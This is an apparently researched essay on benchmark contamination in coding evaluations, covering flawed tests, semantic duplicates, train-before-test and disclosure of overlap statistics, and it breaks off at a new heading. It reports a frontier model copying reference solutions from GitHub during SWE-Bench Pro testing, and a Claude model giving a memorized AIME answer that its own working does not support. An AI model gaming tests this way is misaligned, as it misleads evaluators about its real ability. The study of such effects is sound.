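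In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test PriCoder, their method for teaching models to use an unfamiliar software library. The model writes its own practice problems from the library's documentation, keeps those whose solutions pass automatic checks, and trains on them. The benchmark has 169 hand-written tasks for ndonnx, a library from 2024. To check how well the models already knew ndonnx, the researchers asked them for the exact form of its functions. The models were right at most about 1% of the time, even with five attempts.

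Training on about 20,000 practice problems roughly doubled the models' scores. To find out whether problems that resembled the benchmark were responsible, the researchers removed three kinds of training sample:

- samples that used exactly the same set of library functions as a benchmark task;
- the 5% whose problem statements were closest to the benchmark;
- the 5% whose solutions were closest to the benchmark.

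This removed about 8% of the data. For comparison, they deleted the same number of samples at random and trained another copy.

| Training data | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@5 | LLaMA, pass@1 | LLaMA, pass@5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 23.4 | 35.4 | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| All practice problems | 48.0 | 62.8 | 32.3 | 50.6 |
| Without the most similar | 46.6 | 57.8 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
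| Without a random selection of equal size | 46.8 | 58.4 | 32.4 | 49.6 |

Qwen's pass@5 fell by 4.9 points when the most similar samples were deleted and by 4.3 points when samples were deleted at random. Without the random deletion, the first drop would look like an effect of similarity. Scores after the two kinds of deletion differ by at most 0.18 points for pass@1 and 0.62 points for pass@5. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with new practice problems, scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.5 points, so these differences are within the normal variation between runs.

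The gains therefore didn't depend on the closest matches. This doesn't show that close matches are harmless in general, because the practice problems contained few of them. Only about half a percent of the samples used the same set of functions as any benchmark task. The 5% cut-offs may also have mostly removed samples for a few benchmark tasks that had many similar ones, leaving the closest match for other tasks in place. A stronger test would add real duplicates for a random half of the tasks.

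The gains came from training on material about the library itself. A filter for near-copies would have classed most of that material as novel. Models that trained on practice problems for a different library gained nothing on this benchmark, so getting used to the format doesn't explain the improvement.

### Tests that demand unstated details

Flawed tests create a different problem, because exposure can then raise a score without helping the model fix the bug. OpenAI examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

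- In 35.5%, the tests insist on details of the implementation that a correct fix doesn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for functions that the description never mentions.
- The remaining 5.1% have other problems.

These are shares of the tasks that were difficult for o3, so they overstate how common flawed tasks are in the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%.

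One such task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The user asks for diagrams that include type information. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the issue, so even a good solution fails if it uses a different name. A model that has seen the gold patch, or a later version of pylint, may know the name.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning on a Django task showed this kind of knowledge. The tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1, a detail that apparently came from the release notes. The notes describe the change but don't contain the patch, so a search of the training data for copies of the gold patch would miss them.

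Suppose two models can each fix 80 of 100 bugs, including 16 of the 20 whose tests require a name the task doesn't state. If only one model has been exposed to the names, it scores 80% and the other scores 64%. Exposure causes the 16-point gap, although the models are equally good at fixing bugs. The lower score is the misleading one, because the tests rejected 16 working fixes. Filtering out every familiar task wouldn't correct this, because both models would still fail any flawed tasks that neither had seen, regardless of skill.

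Flawed tests that require names the task doesn't mention can also help detect exposure. If a model regularly guesses arbitrary names of this kind, it has probably seen them somewhere. The names need to be arbitrary because a good engineer might also call a function that returns annotations `get_annotation`.

OpenAI responded to the first audit by recommending SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of that benchmark and retracted the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the audit found misleading instructions and tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

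By then, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The new score is higher than one would expect from honest work on a benchmark with so many broken tasks. According to the engineers, weak tests were the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks. About another 25% had other flaws, which should mostly make a task harder. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 75%. Some of them can presumably still be solved by a good guess, so a score above 75% is a reason to suspect exposure but doesn't prove it.

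### SWE-Bench Pro after the repairs

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. In 141 of the repaired or discarded tasks, the main defect was a test that required something the instructions never stated. The engineers required the instructions to mention every behavior that the hidden tests check, without explaining how the reference solution achieves it. When they changed the instructions for a task that the audits had flagged, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve it from the new instructions.

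One task asks for a program to list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test expects "Sample", but the original instructions led models to answer "Sample.app". None of the five tested systems solved this task with the original instructions, and all five solved it once the instructions said to drop the ending. Dan and colleagues compared 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. The models evidently had the skill for these tasks but lacked information that the original instructions left out.

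The researchers also found that some models looked up the answers. In one set of runs, a frontier model solved 351 tasks by copying reference solutions from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 account for almost 16 points on the original benchmark. Comparing patches can't show whether a model remembered a solution from training or downloaded it during the test, because the copied patch looks the same either way. The new version blocks network access while the model works and grades the patch in a fresh copy of the project.

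The 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark. Claude Opus 5 came first, with four failures. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.9 points, compared with 14.6 points in Anthropic's results on the original benchmark. Better instructions could have removed an advantage that came from knowing unstated details, and blocking the network could have had a similar effect. But a lead also has to shrink as both scores approach 100%. The relative difference in failures grew even though the lead in points shrank. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 1.7 times as many tasks as Opus 5 on the original benchmark and about seven times as many on the repaired one. The test setups also differed, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

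The projects and their fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions don't prevent memorization during training. For the best models, a novelty filter can no longer reveal much about memorization. If it removed any 15% of the tasks, Opus 5's score on the rest would be between 99.3% and 100%. Removing half the tasks couldn't lower the score below 98.7%. The results would look the same whether a model had memorized every patch or solved every task honestly.

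A set of 51 harder tasks leaves more room for scores to differ, and they range from 52.9% to 98.0%. The set includes only tasks that at least two of five model families failed, so it probably excludes tasks whose solutions most models remember. However, the engineers edited the instructions for 39 of the 51 after selecting them, and some may have qualified only because their original instructions were bad. Opus 5 also solves all but one of the 51 tasks.

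## Score gains on tasks with no close match in training data

A novelty filter removes the items a model was exposed to in training, and the score on the rest is used to measure skill on new problems. This works only if exposure to an item doesn't affect scores on the others. Training on some of a benchmark's items may also help with the rest, in which case the filtered score is inflated even if every item is correctly labeled as exposed or new.

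### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and then scoring it on both halves. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR, whose murder mysteries each have two suspects. They trained some copies of the model on exact duplicates, others on semantic duplicates, and another on texts that had high embedding similarity to the benchmark but were not duplicates. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 made the semantic duplicates by rewording each problem five times and writing five different solutions that passed the item's tests.

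The table shows the results for MBPP, along with scores on HumanEval, which served as a related benchmark for comparison.

| Training data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

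Exact duplicates added 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 and 7.2.

A novelty filter would therefore work much better against exact duplicates than against semantic ones. The model trained on exact duplicates scores 55.9% on the whole benchmark, 9.5 points above the original model, and dropping the seen half reduces that gain by 7.1 points. The model trained on semantic duplicates scores about 54.4%, a gain of 8 points, and dropping the seen half reduces the gain by less than one point.

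With 210 items in each half, the 7.2-point gain on unseen items is uncertain. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −2 to 17 points. A paired comparison would probably narrow this to about 1 to 14, but it requires the item-level results.

Olmo 3 initially scored 66.0% on MuSR. After training on exact duplicates, it scored 87.9% on the seen half and 87.3% on the unseen half. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores by about as much. A filter with perfect labels would leave almost all of this 21-point gain in the score.

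On ZebraLogic, training on exact duplicates raised the score from 36.9% to 48.4% on seen puzzles and 43.4% on unseen ones. Training on semantic duplicates hardly helped on either half, and one kind lowered both scores by more than 8 points. Olmo 3's earlier training data contained about half of these puzzles word for word, so the model had already been trained on many of the "unseen" ones.

Fine-tuning on the similar texts that weren't duplicates raised the MBPP score by only 2.4 points and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that similarity alone doesn't raise scores. However, these texts came from Olmo 3's own training data, so the model had probably already learned most of what it could from them. The drop on ZebraLogic also suggests that this kind of fine-tuning can harm the model, which could hide a small benefit.

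### The jump on HumanEval

Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern shallow generalization, meaning that gains spread to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MuSR fits this description. Scores on True Detective, the set of detective puzzles used as its comparison benchmark, were 28.3% before training on duplicates and between 27.7% and 29.8% after.

MBPP is an exception, because semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than they raised the score on unseen MBPP items. The 95% interval for the HumanEval gain stays above zero even without pairing, at about 1 to 22 points. On code, the evidence for broader learning is therefore stronger than the evidence for a gain within the benchmark.

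The variety of the training data may explain this. *soft contamination*, an earlier draft of the study on the website of co-author Gavin Leech, suggests that the semantic duplicates were rich enough to require some generalization. Opus 4.5, a stronger model than Olmo 3, had to take a different approach in each solution to a problem and explain each line in a comment above it, so Olmo 3 was trained on several explained ways to write each function. Exact duplicates lacked this variety, and the model trained on them scored 17.8 points lower on HumanEval, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

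HumanEval may also be too similar to MBPP to show how well the learning generalizes, since both test short Python functions. A gain on repository-level tasks would be better evidence of general programming skill, but the study didn't include such tasks.

The MuSR gains also depend partly on which model wrote the training answers. Olmo 3 trained on worked reasoning from a teacher model. After training on exact duplicates, it reached 87.1% with Opus 4.5 as the teacher and 82.5% with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The teachers score 91.6% and 84.0% on MuSR. Duplicates in web-crawled data usually lack worked reasoning, so they may have a smaller effect.

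### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Training data normally contains far fewer duplicates than these fine-tuning sets did. To test a more realistic amount, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) on 10,000 ordinary training examples. In a second version, they replaced 500 examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of the 125 items in the seen half. The rate of 4 in 10,000 per item comes from their estimate for MBPP in Olmo 3's training data.

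The table shows scores after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Seen items, clean data | Seen items, with duplicates | Unseen items, clean data | Unseen items, with duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5% | 69.4% | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4% | 73.6% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3% | 77.6% | 63.3% | 74.7% |

On unseen items, the duplicates were worth 9.9 to 11.4 points, and all three differences are statistically significant. Removing the seen items would take away less than a fifth of the total gain. (The earlier draft put the gain on unseen items at 13 to 19 points, so the estimate has come down between versions.)

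The Olmo 3 result is the weakest. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4% on unseen items and the model trained with duplicates scored 56.5%. The clean model then fell to 51.0%, while the model trained with duplicates improved and finished only 5.0 points above the clean model's five-pass score. The Qwen results don't have this problem, because both clean models improved on unseen items between the fifth and tenth passes.

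The test may also be unrealistic. MuSR has no duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, so its natural rate there is zero. The test instead borrows the rate for MBPP, whose basic problems are common on the web. Because the researchers duplicated all 125 items at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and Olmo 3 started at 49.8% on the unseen items. The duplicates may mainly have taught it how to approach this kind of puzzle.

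Spiesberger and colleagues did not run this test on a code benchmark, so the evidence on code comes from the MBPP experiment. Every training text in that experiment was a duplicate, and scores also rose on HumanEval.

Results from fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining, the much longer first stage of training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* added copies of a mathematics test to the pretraining data of small models of up to 344 million parameters. The models' scores rose through memorization, not generalization. *The Contamination Paradox* cites work from 2025 in which leaked test items had little or no effect on models trained on a very large amount of data for their size, as frontier models usually are. Neither result rules out a gain from semantic duplicates, which are more varied than repeated copies of a test.

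### Training on the test task

Scores can also rise when the training data contains no duplicates of the test problems. In 2021, Austin and colleagues fine-tuned models on 374 MBPP problems and tested them on 500 others. For most model sizes, fine-tuning raised scores about 10 points above those from prompting with solved examples. On MathQA-Python, a set of mathematical word problems to be solved with short programs, fine-tuning on 19,209 separate problems raised the largest model's score from 33.4% to 83.8%.

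Training on separate problems of the same kind as the test problems is standard practice in machine learning and isn't considered cheating. But it gives a model an advantage over one without that training, and a novelty filter won't detect that advantage.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. Examples include adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing the mix of training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't consider this malpractice, but they show that it can distort comparisons.

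One study compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. With the same pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks.

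Changing the question format helped rule out memorized questions as the explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, a model normally doesn't see the answer options together. The evaluation software checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Older and newer models did about equally well in this format, but the newer models led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests.

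For coding benchmarks, the equivalent might be practice at editing files through a particular set of tools or at writing patches that satisfy a project's tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that work in a terminal. It checks them against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, using exact matching, near-duplicate search and a comparison of meaning. Even if no task matches a benchmark item, a model trained on these tasks has had a lot of practice at terminal work. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) audits about six million fine-tuning examples for leaked benchmark items and explicitly treats training on related tasks as a separate matter.

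Pretraining data can also raise benchmark scores without containing the benchmark's items. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to the training examples of ten benchmarks and removed text that overlapped with the test items. Even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the benchmark examples. Models trained on the highest-ranked documents used about half as much computation to match the benchmark performance of models trained on a strong existing dataset.

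None of those benchmarks tests coding, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only duplicates matter. The similar texts that did not help Olmo 3 were a small fine-tuning set from data it had already been trained on, whereas here the selection affected all of pretraining.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning all models on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

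To check the method, they fine-tuned a set of older models on the task data. The tuned models scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. Fine-tuning models on the same data before comparing them can therefore remove nearly all of an advantage that comes from task training.

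Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings from two benchmarks agree, where 1 means identical rankings and values around 0 mean unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with the method. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in opposite orders 24% of the time without the method and 12% of the time with it.

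None of the 24 benchmarks tests coding, and the method would be hard to apply to common coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, but MBPP has 374 and HumanEval has only test items. The method also requires fine-tuning every model in the same way, which outsiders usually can't do with closed models. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters.

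The choice of training data also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs no separate training set. It trains the model on a single solved example and then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding answers that match the model's most frequent one. After this training, the 27-point average lead of several fine-tuned models over their base model nearly disappeared.

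Training on the test questions can itself cause overfitting, so Wang and Heckel checked for this by training on half of the questions and testing on the other half. They found nearly equal scores on the two halves, which rules out a benefit confined to the practiced questions. But Olmo 3 also had nearly equal scores on the two halves of MuSR, so the check can't distinguish better reasoning from practice at one benchmark. The reward would also need a different design for code, since two correct programs rarely have the same text.

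Equal preparation could also change what developers aim for. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a leaderboard as a game between developers who can tune their models to the benchmark. Under current practice, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer could always gain by changing strategy alone. If the organizers tune every model before testing, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and in it the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality.

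### Reporting a control benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field next to the target benchmark, which is easier and also works for closed models. If a new model gains on the target but not on the control, its improvement may be shallow.

The experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues show why the choice of control matters. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, so the puzzles may be too hard for any improvement to show. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC, a set of school science questions with little connection to logic puzzles. HumanEval has the opposite problem as a control for MBPP, because training for MBPP may directly prepare a model for HumanEval. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that their controls are imperfect and advise choosing one on which the model scores well above chance.

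Some developers already publish suitable pairs of scores. In Anthropic's July system card, Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about 10 points on both SWE-bench Pro and the newly written DeepSWE. The DeepSWE gain serves as the control and gives no sign that the SWE-bench Pro gain was shallow. But DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so even in a paired comparison, the 95% interval for its gain is roughly 1 to 18 points. Measuring that gain to within 3 points would take about 900 tasks.

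Gains on both benchmarks don't prove broad skill either. A developer may have trained on material similar to both, and once a control is a standard part of every release, developers will target it too.

### When familiarity is what users need

Spiesberger and colleagues raise what they call a fundamental objection to their own project. Developers may no longer aim for models that can handle tasks unlike anything in training, and instead try to cover every common task in training. A programmer who needs a function to flatten a nested list doesn't care whether the model has seen a hundred like it, and a novelty filter removes the items most relevant to that programmer.

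This is a good argument for publishing the full score, but that score predicts a user's results only if the user's work has the same mix of familiar and novel tasks as the benchmark. In the earlier example, model A passes 80% of familiar items and 40% of novel ones, while model B passes 70% and 50%. If 80% of a user's tasks are familiar, A succeeds 72% of the time and B 66%. If only 20% are familiar, A succeeds 48% of the time and B 54%. Someone who has both the familiar and the novel scores can do this calculation for their own mix of tasks.

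The argument also assumes that training covers users' tasks as well as it covers the benchmark's. Developers can see the benchmark, so they can easily cover its tasks better. In the study of pretraining data, models trained on documents that resembled ten benchmarks did best on those ten, but their broader abilities were weaker. When the researchers instead selected documents that resembled 39 other benchmarks, the resulting models still matched or beat models trained on the existing dataset on the original ten. The benefits of wide coverage therefore seem to extend to tasks that nobody targeted, which supports the case for familiarity as long as the training is broad.

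Spiesberger and colleagues reply that developers who rely on coverage should say so, and that even very good coverage may not amount to handling new kinds of tasks. The difference matters for repository-level work because a company's private code may contain ordinary bugs of a kind that appears thousands of times in training data, but in a project whose files and functions do not appear there. Models did worse on SWE-bench Verified after researchers disguised its projects, so a score on well-known projects may overstate how well a model would do on the company's code.

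## Publishing overlap statistics with every score

Users can weigh a model's scores on familiar and novel tasks only if somebody publishes them. For most leading models, only the developer has the training data needed to tell which tasks are familiar. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who report results on a public test set should also publish overlap statistics for it, release their training data, or both. They compare this to the norm in statistics of publishing a confidence interval with a result.

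Under the proposal, developers would report overlap only for the benchmarks on which they publish scores, and they could measure it however they like. They wouldn't have to remove any items or recalculate the score. Zhang and colleagues avoid the word "contamination" partly because they don't think overlap is necessarily bad.

Zhang and colleagues expect disclosure to settle disputes that now go unresolved. Critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI denied it, and outsiders had no good way to check. An overlap figure could help establish what was in the training data in a case like this. The researchers go further and write that such figures would have made clear that overlap contributed significantly to some celebrated results. But an overlap figure alone can't show how much the exposure changed a score.

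The comparison with confidence intervals is also limited because anyone can compute a simple interval from a score and the number of items, while overlap depends on a corpus that outsiders can't see and a measure that the developer picks. Overlap statistics are more like a company's accounts, which are useful to investors because accountants follow common rules and auditors check the books.

### What 30 developers disclosed in 2024

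Zhang and colleagues surveyed 30 developers, most of them chosen from a public leaderboard. For each developer, they took the latest flagship model with benchmark results published before September 1, 2024. The survey therefore covers models such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are long out of date. They read the developers' papers, technical reports and websites, and searched them for words such as "contamination" and "overlap".

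A model scored 1 if its training data was public, or if its developer reported overlap for the benchmarks it used, with a clear method and enough detail. Other models scored 0. Zhang and colleagues didn't judge the quality of the method, and they treated filtering benchmark items out of the training data as implying zero overlap. They contacted the developer of every model that scored 0 and invited it to object or disclose more.

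Nine of the 30 models scored 1. Four of them have public training data: Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2. The other five are GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence. Alibaba, Writer and Apple supplied the necessary information only after Zhang and colleagues asked for it, so the count would otherwise have been six. (The paper's introduction puts the number of models that fell short at 23, but its table lists 21.)

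Even a model with a score of 1 may have no overlap figure for coding:

- Meta's analysis covers 15 benchmarks, none of which tests coding.
- Apple filtered its training data against 12 of 24 benchmarks, but HumanEval wasn't one of the 12.
- Alibaba covered HumanEval, MBPP and a multilingual coding benchmark, but not LiveCodeBench, on which it also reported a score.
- Writer searched for 27 test sets and found some overlap with 13, including HumanEval and APPS.

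OpenAI gave overlap results for six of the eight public test sets on which it reported GPT-4's performance.

### Anthropic's system cards since then

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 in the survey because Anthropic had published no analysis. In November 2025, Anthropic included a section on decontamination in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It describes three filters:

1. The first removes documents that contain at least five exact question-answer pairs from the benchmarks.
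2. The second is for longer items. It compares runs of 20 tokens and removes documents with more than 40% overlap with a benchmark.
3. The third removes documents that contain a canary string, an arbitrary sequence of characters that benchmark builders add to their files so that developers can recognize and exclude them.

Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for pieces of the benchmarks.

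These thresholds leave gaps. A blog post that quotes four questions with their answers would pass the first filter. The effect of the second depends on whether the 40% is a share of the item's 20-token runs or the page's, which Anthropic doesn't specify in the card. A 5,000-token web page that includes a 500-token item contains all 481 of the item's runs, but these make up less than 10% of the page's runs. The filter would remove this page if the 40% is a share of the item's runs and keep it if it's a share of the page's.

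Anthropic writes that its checks confirmed low contamination for many benchmarks, but it gives no percentage for any of them. It does describe one case where its filtering failed. On a problem from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model reached the fraction 27,903/32,768 and only had to add the numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem, which doesn't follow from its work. Anthropic found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models had passed through the filters.

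This example shows a flaw in the survey's scoring rule. Anthropic's description of its filters might well have earned it a 1, with an implicit overlap of zero for AIME, even though AIME material was still in the training data. Readers need to know what test material remained after filtering, and a description of the filters doesn't give them that.

Developers can also be wrong about their own data. In the first version of the same card, Anthropic stated that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. It later corrected the card to say that the training data had mixed the public training and test sets, and it replaced its public test set scores with scores on a set it hadn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues had warned that developers may not have good internal records of what each stage of training contained.

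Disclosure does not increase steadily across Anthropic's later cards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave contamination its own section in the Mythos Preview card, with the memorization screen for SWE-bench and a new filter for benchmark images. Its finding about CharXiv's question-answer pairs comes close to an overlap statistic, though not for code. Neither the June card nor the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a contamination section. In the September card, Anthropic reports 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro without an overlap figure or a memorization screen. The model's knowledge extends to June 2026, so its training data could include many months of public discussion of that benchmark.

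Other companies seem to disclose even less. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than the other two companies but had stopped disclosing some details. The April card had a contamination section and the June card does not, which fits this finding.

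NVIDIA has made some progress. It scored 0 in the survey, but its 2026 report on the Nemotron 3.5 models gives the share of benchmark questions with a match in the training data. Zhang and colleagues want this kind of statistic, although NVIDIA's figure describes the data before the matches were removed.

### Private tests, canary strings and other alternatives

Some researchers try to avoid the problem instead of measuring it, most simply by keeping the test private. In its June card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.6% on the public part of a benchmark of legal work and 10.4% on a set held back by Harvey, a legal software company. These scores give no sign that publication helped the model, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

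Outsiders have to trust whoever holds a private test. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they were public. If they had been private, only their owner could have found them. A private test can also leak if a company keeps the questions that the owner sends to its model.

New tests have to be replaced regularly as models are trained on newer data, which makes it harder to measure progress over several years.

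Canary strings are easy to add to a benchmark. Developers can search for them before training, and a model that reproduces one has probably seen the benchmark's files or a copy of them. But they only work if people who copy an item also copy the string, and if developers exclude files that contain it. Somebody who wants to train on the benchmark can simply delete the string. A model may also have learned the string from a page that discusses it but contains no test items.

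Canaries are a poor fit for repository-level benchmarks. Even if every file released with SWE-bench contained a canary, the gold patches would still appear without one in the histories of Django and the other projects. A developer could filter out every marked file and still train on all of the solutions. Canaries work better for benchmarks with newly written items, such as Terminal-Bench, which includes canaries.

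Black-box detection looks for signs of training data in a model's behavior, without access to the data. Zhang and colleagues describe three methods:

- A researcher gives the model a benchmark's name and the start of an item, then checks whether it completes the item almost word for word.
- Another method looks at the words in a text that the model considers least likely. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising words, and a text from the training data tends to contain fewer.
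- A third uses the order of the items. If a model never saw the benchmark's file, it should find the published order no more likely than a random one. The chance that the published order beats 99 random ones is then only 1%.

The order-based test can give strong evidence that a model trained on the file, but it can't detect solutions scattered across GitHub. More generally, these methods may miss text that appeared only a few times in training, and a developer could train a model not to reveal its training data.

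Zhang and colleagues reply that all these approaches complement disclosure. A developer might report 2% overlap for a public benchmark on which the model scores far higher than on a comparable private one. The gap in scores doesn't prove that the report is false, but it is a good reason to look for reworded copies that the search missed. Black-box tests can serve as a similar check, but both checks require a reported overlap figure.

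### Developers who choose their own measure

Being free to choose a measure makes the proposal easier to adopt, but it also makes the results hard to compare. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google used runs of 8 tokens for PaLM, Meta used runs of more than 10 tokens for Llama 2, and OpenAI used stretches of 50 characters for GPT-4.

The method developers use to count matches is at least as important as the length of the runs. Suppose a problem statement has 100 words, and only the first 13, a stock opening, also appear in the training data. The statement contains 88 runs of 13 words, one of which is in the training data.

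| Measure | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary overlap | Does any run match? | Yes |
| Jaccard overlap | What share of the item's runs match? | 1 of 88, or 1.1% |
| Token overlap | What share of the item's words lie in a matching run? | 13 of 100, or 13% |

(Zhang and colleagues use the name "Jaccard" although they divide by the item's own runs, not by all the runs in both texts.)

A benchmark made up of 200 such items has 100% overlap by the binary measure. Zhang and colleagues also define a stricter category, "likely overlap", for items whose problem and reference solution both have a token overlap of at least 80%. By that standard, the benchmark has zero overlap. A developer could accurately publish either figure.

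Stock phrases are common in coding benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues searched the Pile for matches, their examples for APPS included a standard sentence about the first line of the input. Their examples for HumanEval included a definition of prime numbers and a list pairing the words "zero" to "nine" with digits. None of these matches reveals a solution.

For Llama 3.1, Meta tried several token-overlap cut-offs on each benchmark and kept the one that gave the largest significant difference between the full score and the score on clean items. Because the cut-off can differ between benchmarks, their shares of contaminated items are not comparable, even within the same report. The estimated effects are also likely to be too large, because chance partly determines which cut-off gives the largest difference.

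Zhang and colleagues don't recommend a particular method, and hope that better ones will emerge as more developers publish overlap statistics. In the meantime, developers could report results for several thresholds, or publish each item's overlap so that readers can apply their own thresholds.

### A shared script and a third party

A common script would solve much of the comparability problem. Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure in which a developer doesn't have to show its data to anyone:

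1. A third party publishes the benchmark items and the scripts.
2. The developer runs the first script on its training data. For each item, this measures the overlap of the problem and of the reference solution separately.
3. The third party combines these results into figures for the whole benchmark and publishes them.

The developer's part takes a lot of computation because training sets often take up several terabytes, but one pass through the data is enough. The script holds the runs from all the benchmarks in memory and checks each run in the training data against them. Adding HumanEval's 164 short items to a search that already covers other benchmarks would add very little computation.

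Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but the procedure didn't catch on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives. Almost all the developers they dealt with were willing to share each item's overlap if they didn't have to identify the items. Outsiders can compute the benchmark's overlap from figures without item names, but they can't match those figures to the model's passes and failures. For a score on novel items, the developer would have to identify the items or compute the score itself.

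The third party also has to trust that the developer searched all of its data. It could check this by mixing in control passages from web pages that nearly every large corpus contains. If the search finds hardly any of them, it was probably incomplete. This wouldn't catch a developer who left out only the files with the most overlap, so a stronger guarantee would require an auditor with access to the corpus.

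Developers may worry that overlap figures reveal their data sources. A match with a benchmark built from novels or news articles suggests that the corpus contains those works, which could matter in a copyright dispute. Matches with coding benchmarks are usually less revealing. Overlap with SWE-bench, for example, shows only that the model trained on popular GitHub projects, which readers would have guessed anyway.

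A more serious objection is that disclosure may hurt the developers who disclose the most. Spiesberger and colleagues could find duplicates of MBPP items in Olmo 3's training data only because that data is public, and nobody can run the same search on a closed model. Readers might conclude that Olmo 3's score is less trustworthy, even though closed corpora may well contain more duplicates. Anthropic may have had a similar experience. One blogger says that OpenAI drew attention to the signs of memorization that Anthropic had reported.

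Using the same script for every model would help, because a developer's figure would no longer depend on how thoroughly outsiders can search its data. Leaderboards could also mark missing figures as "unknown" so that readers don't assume the overlap is zero.

### A card for all three routes of exposure

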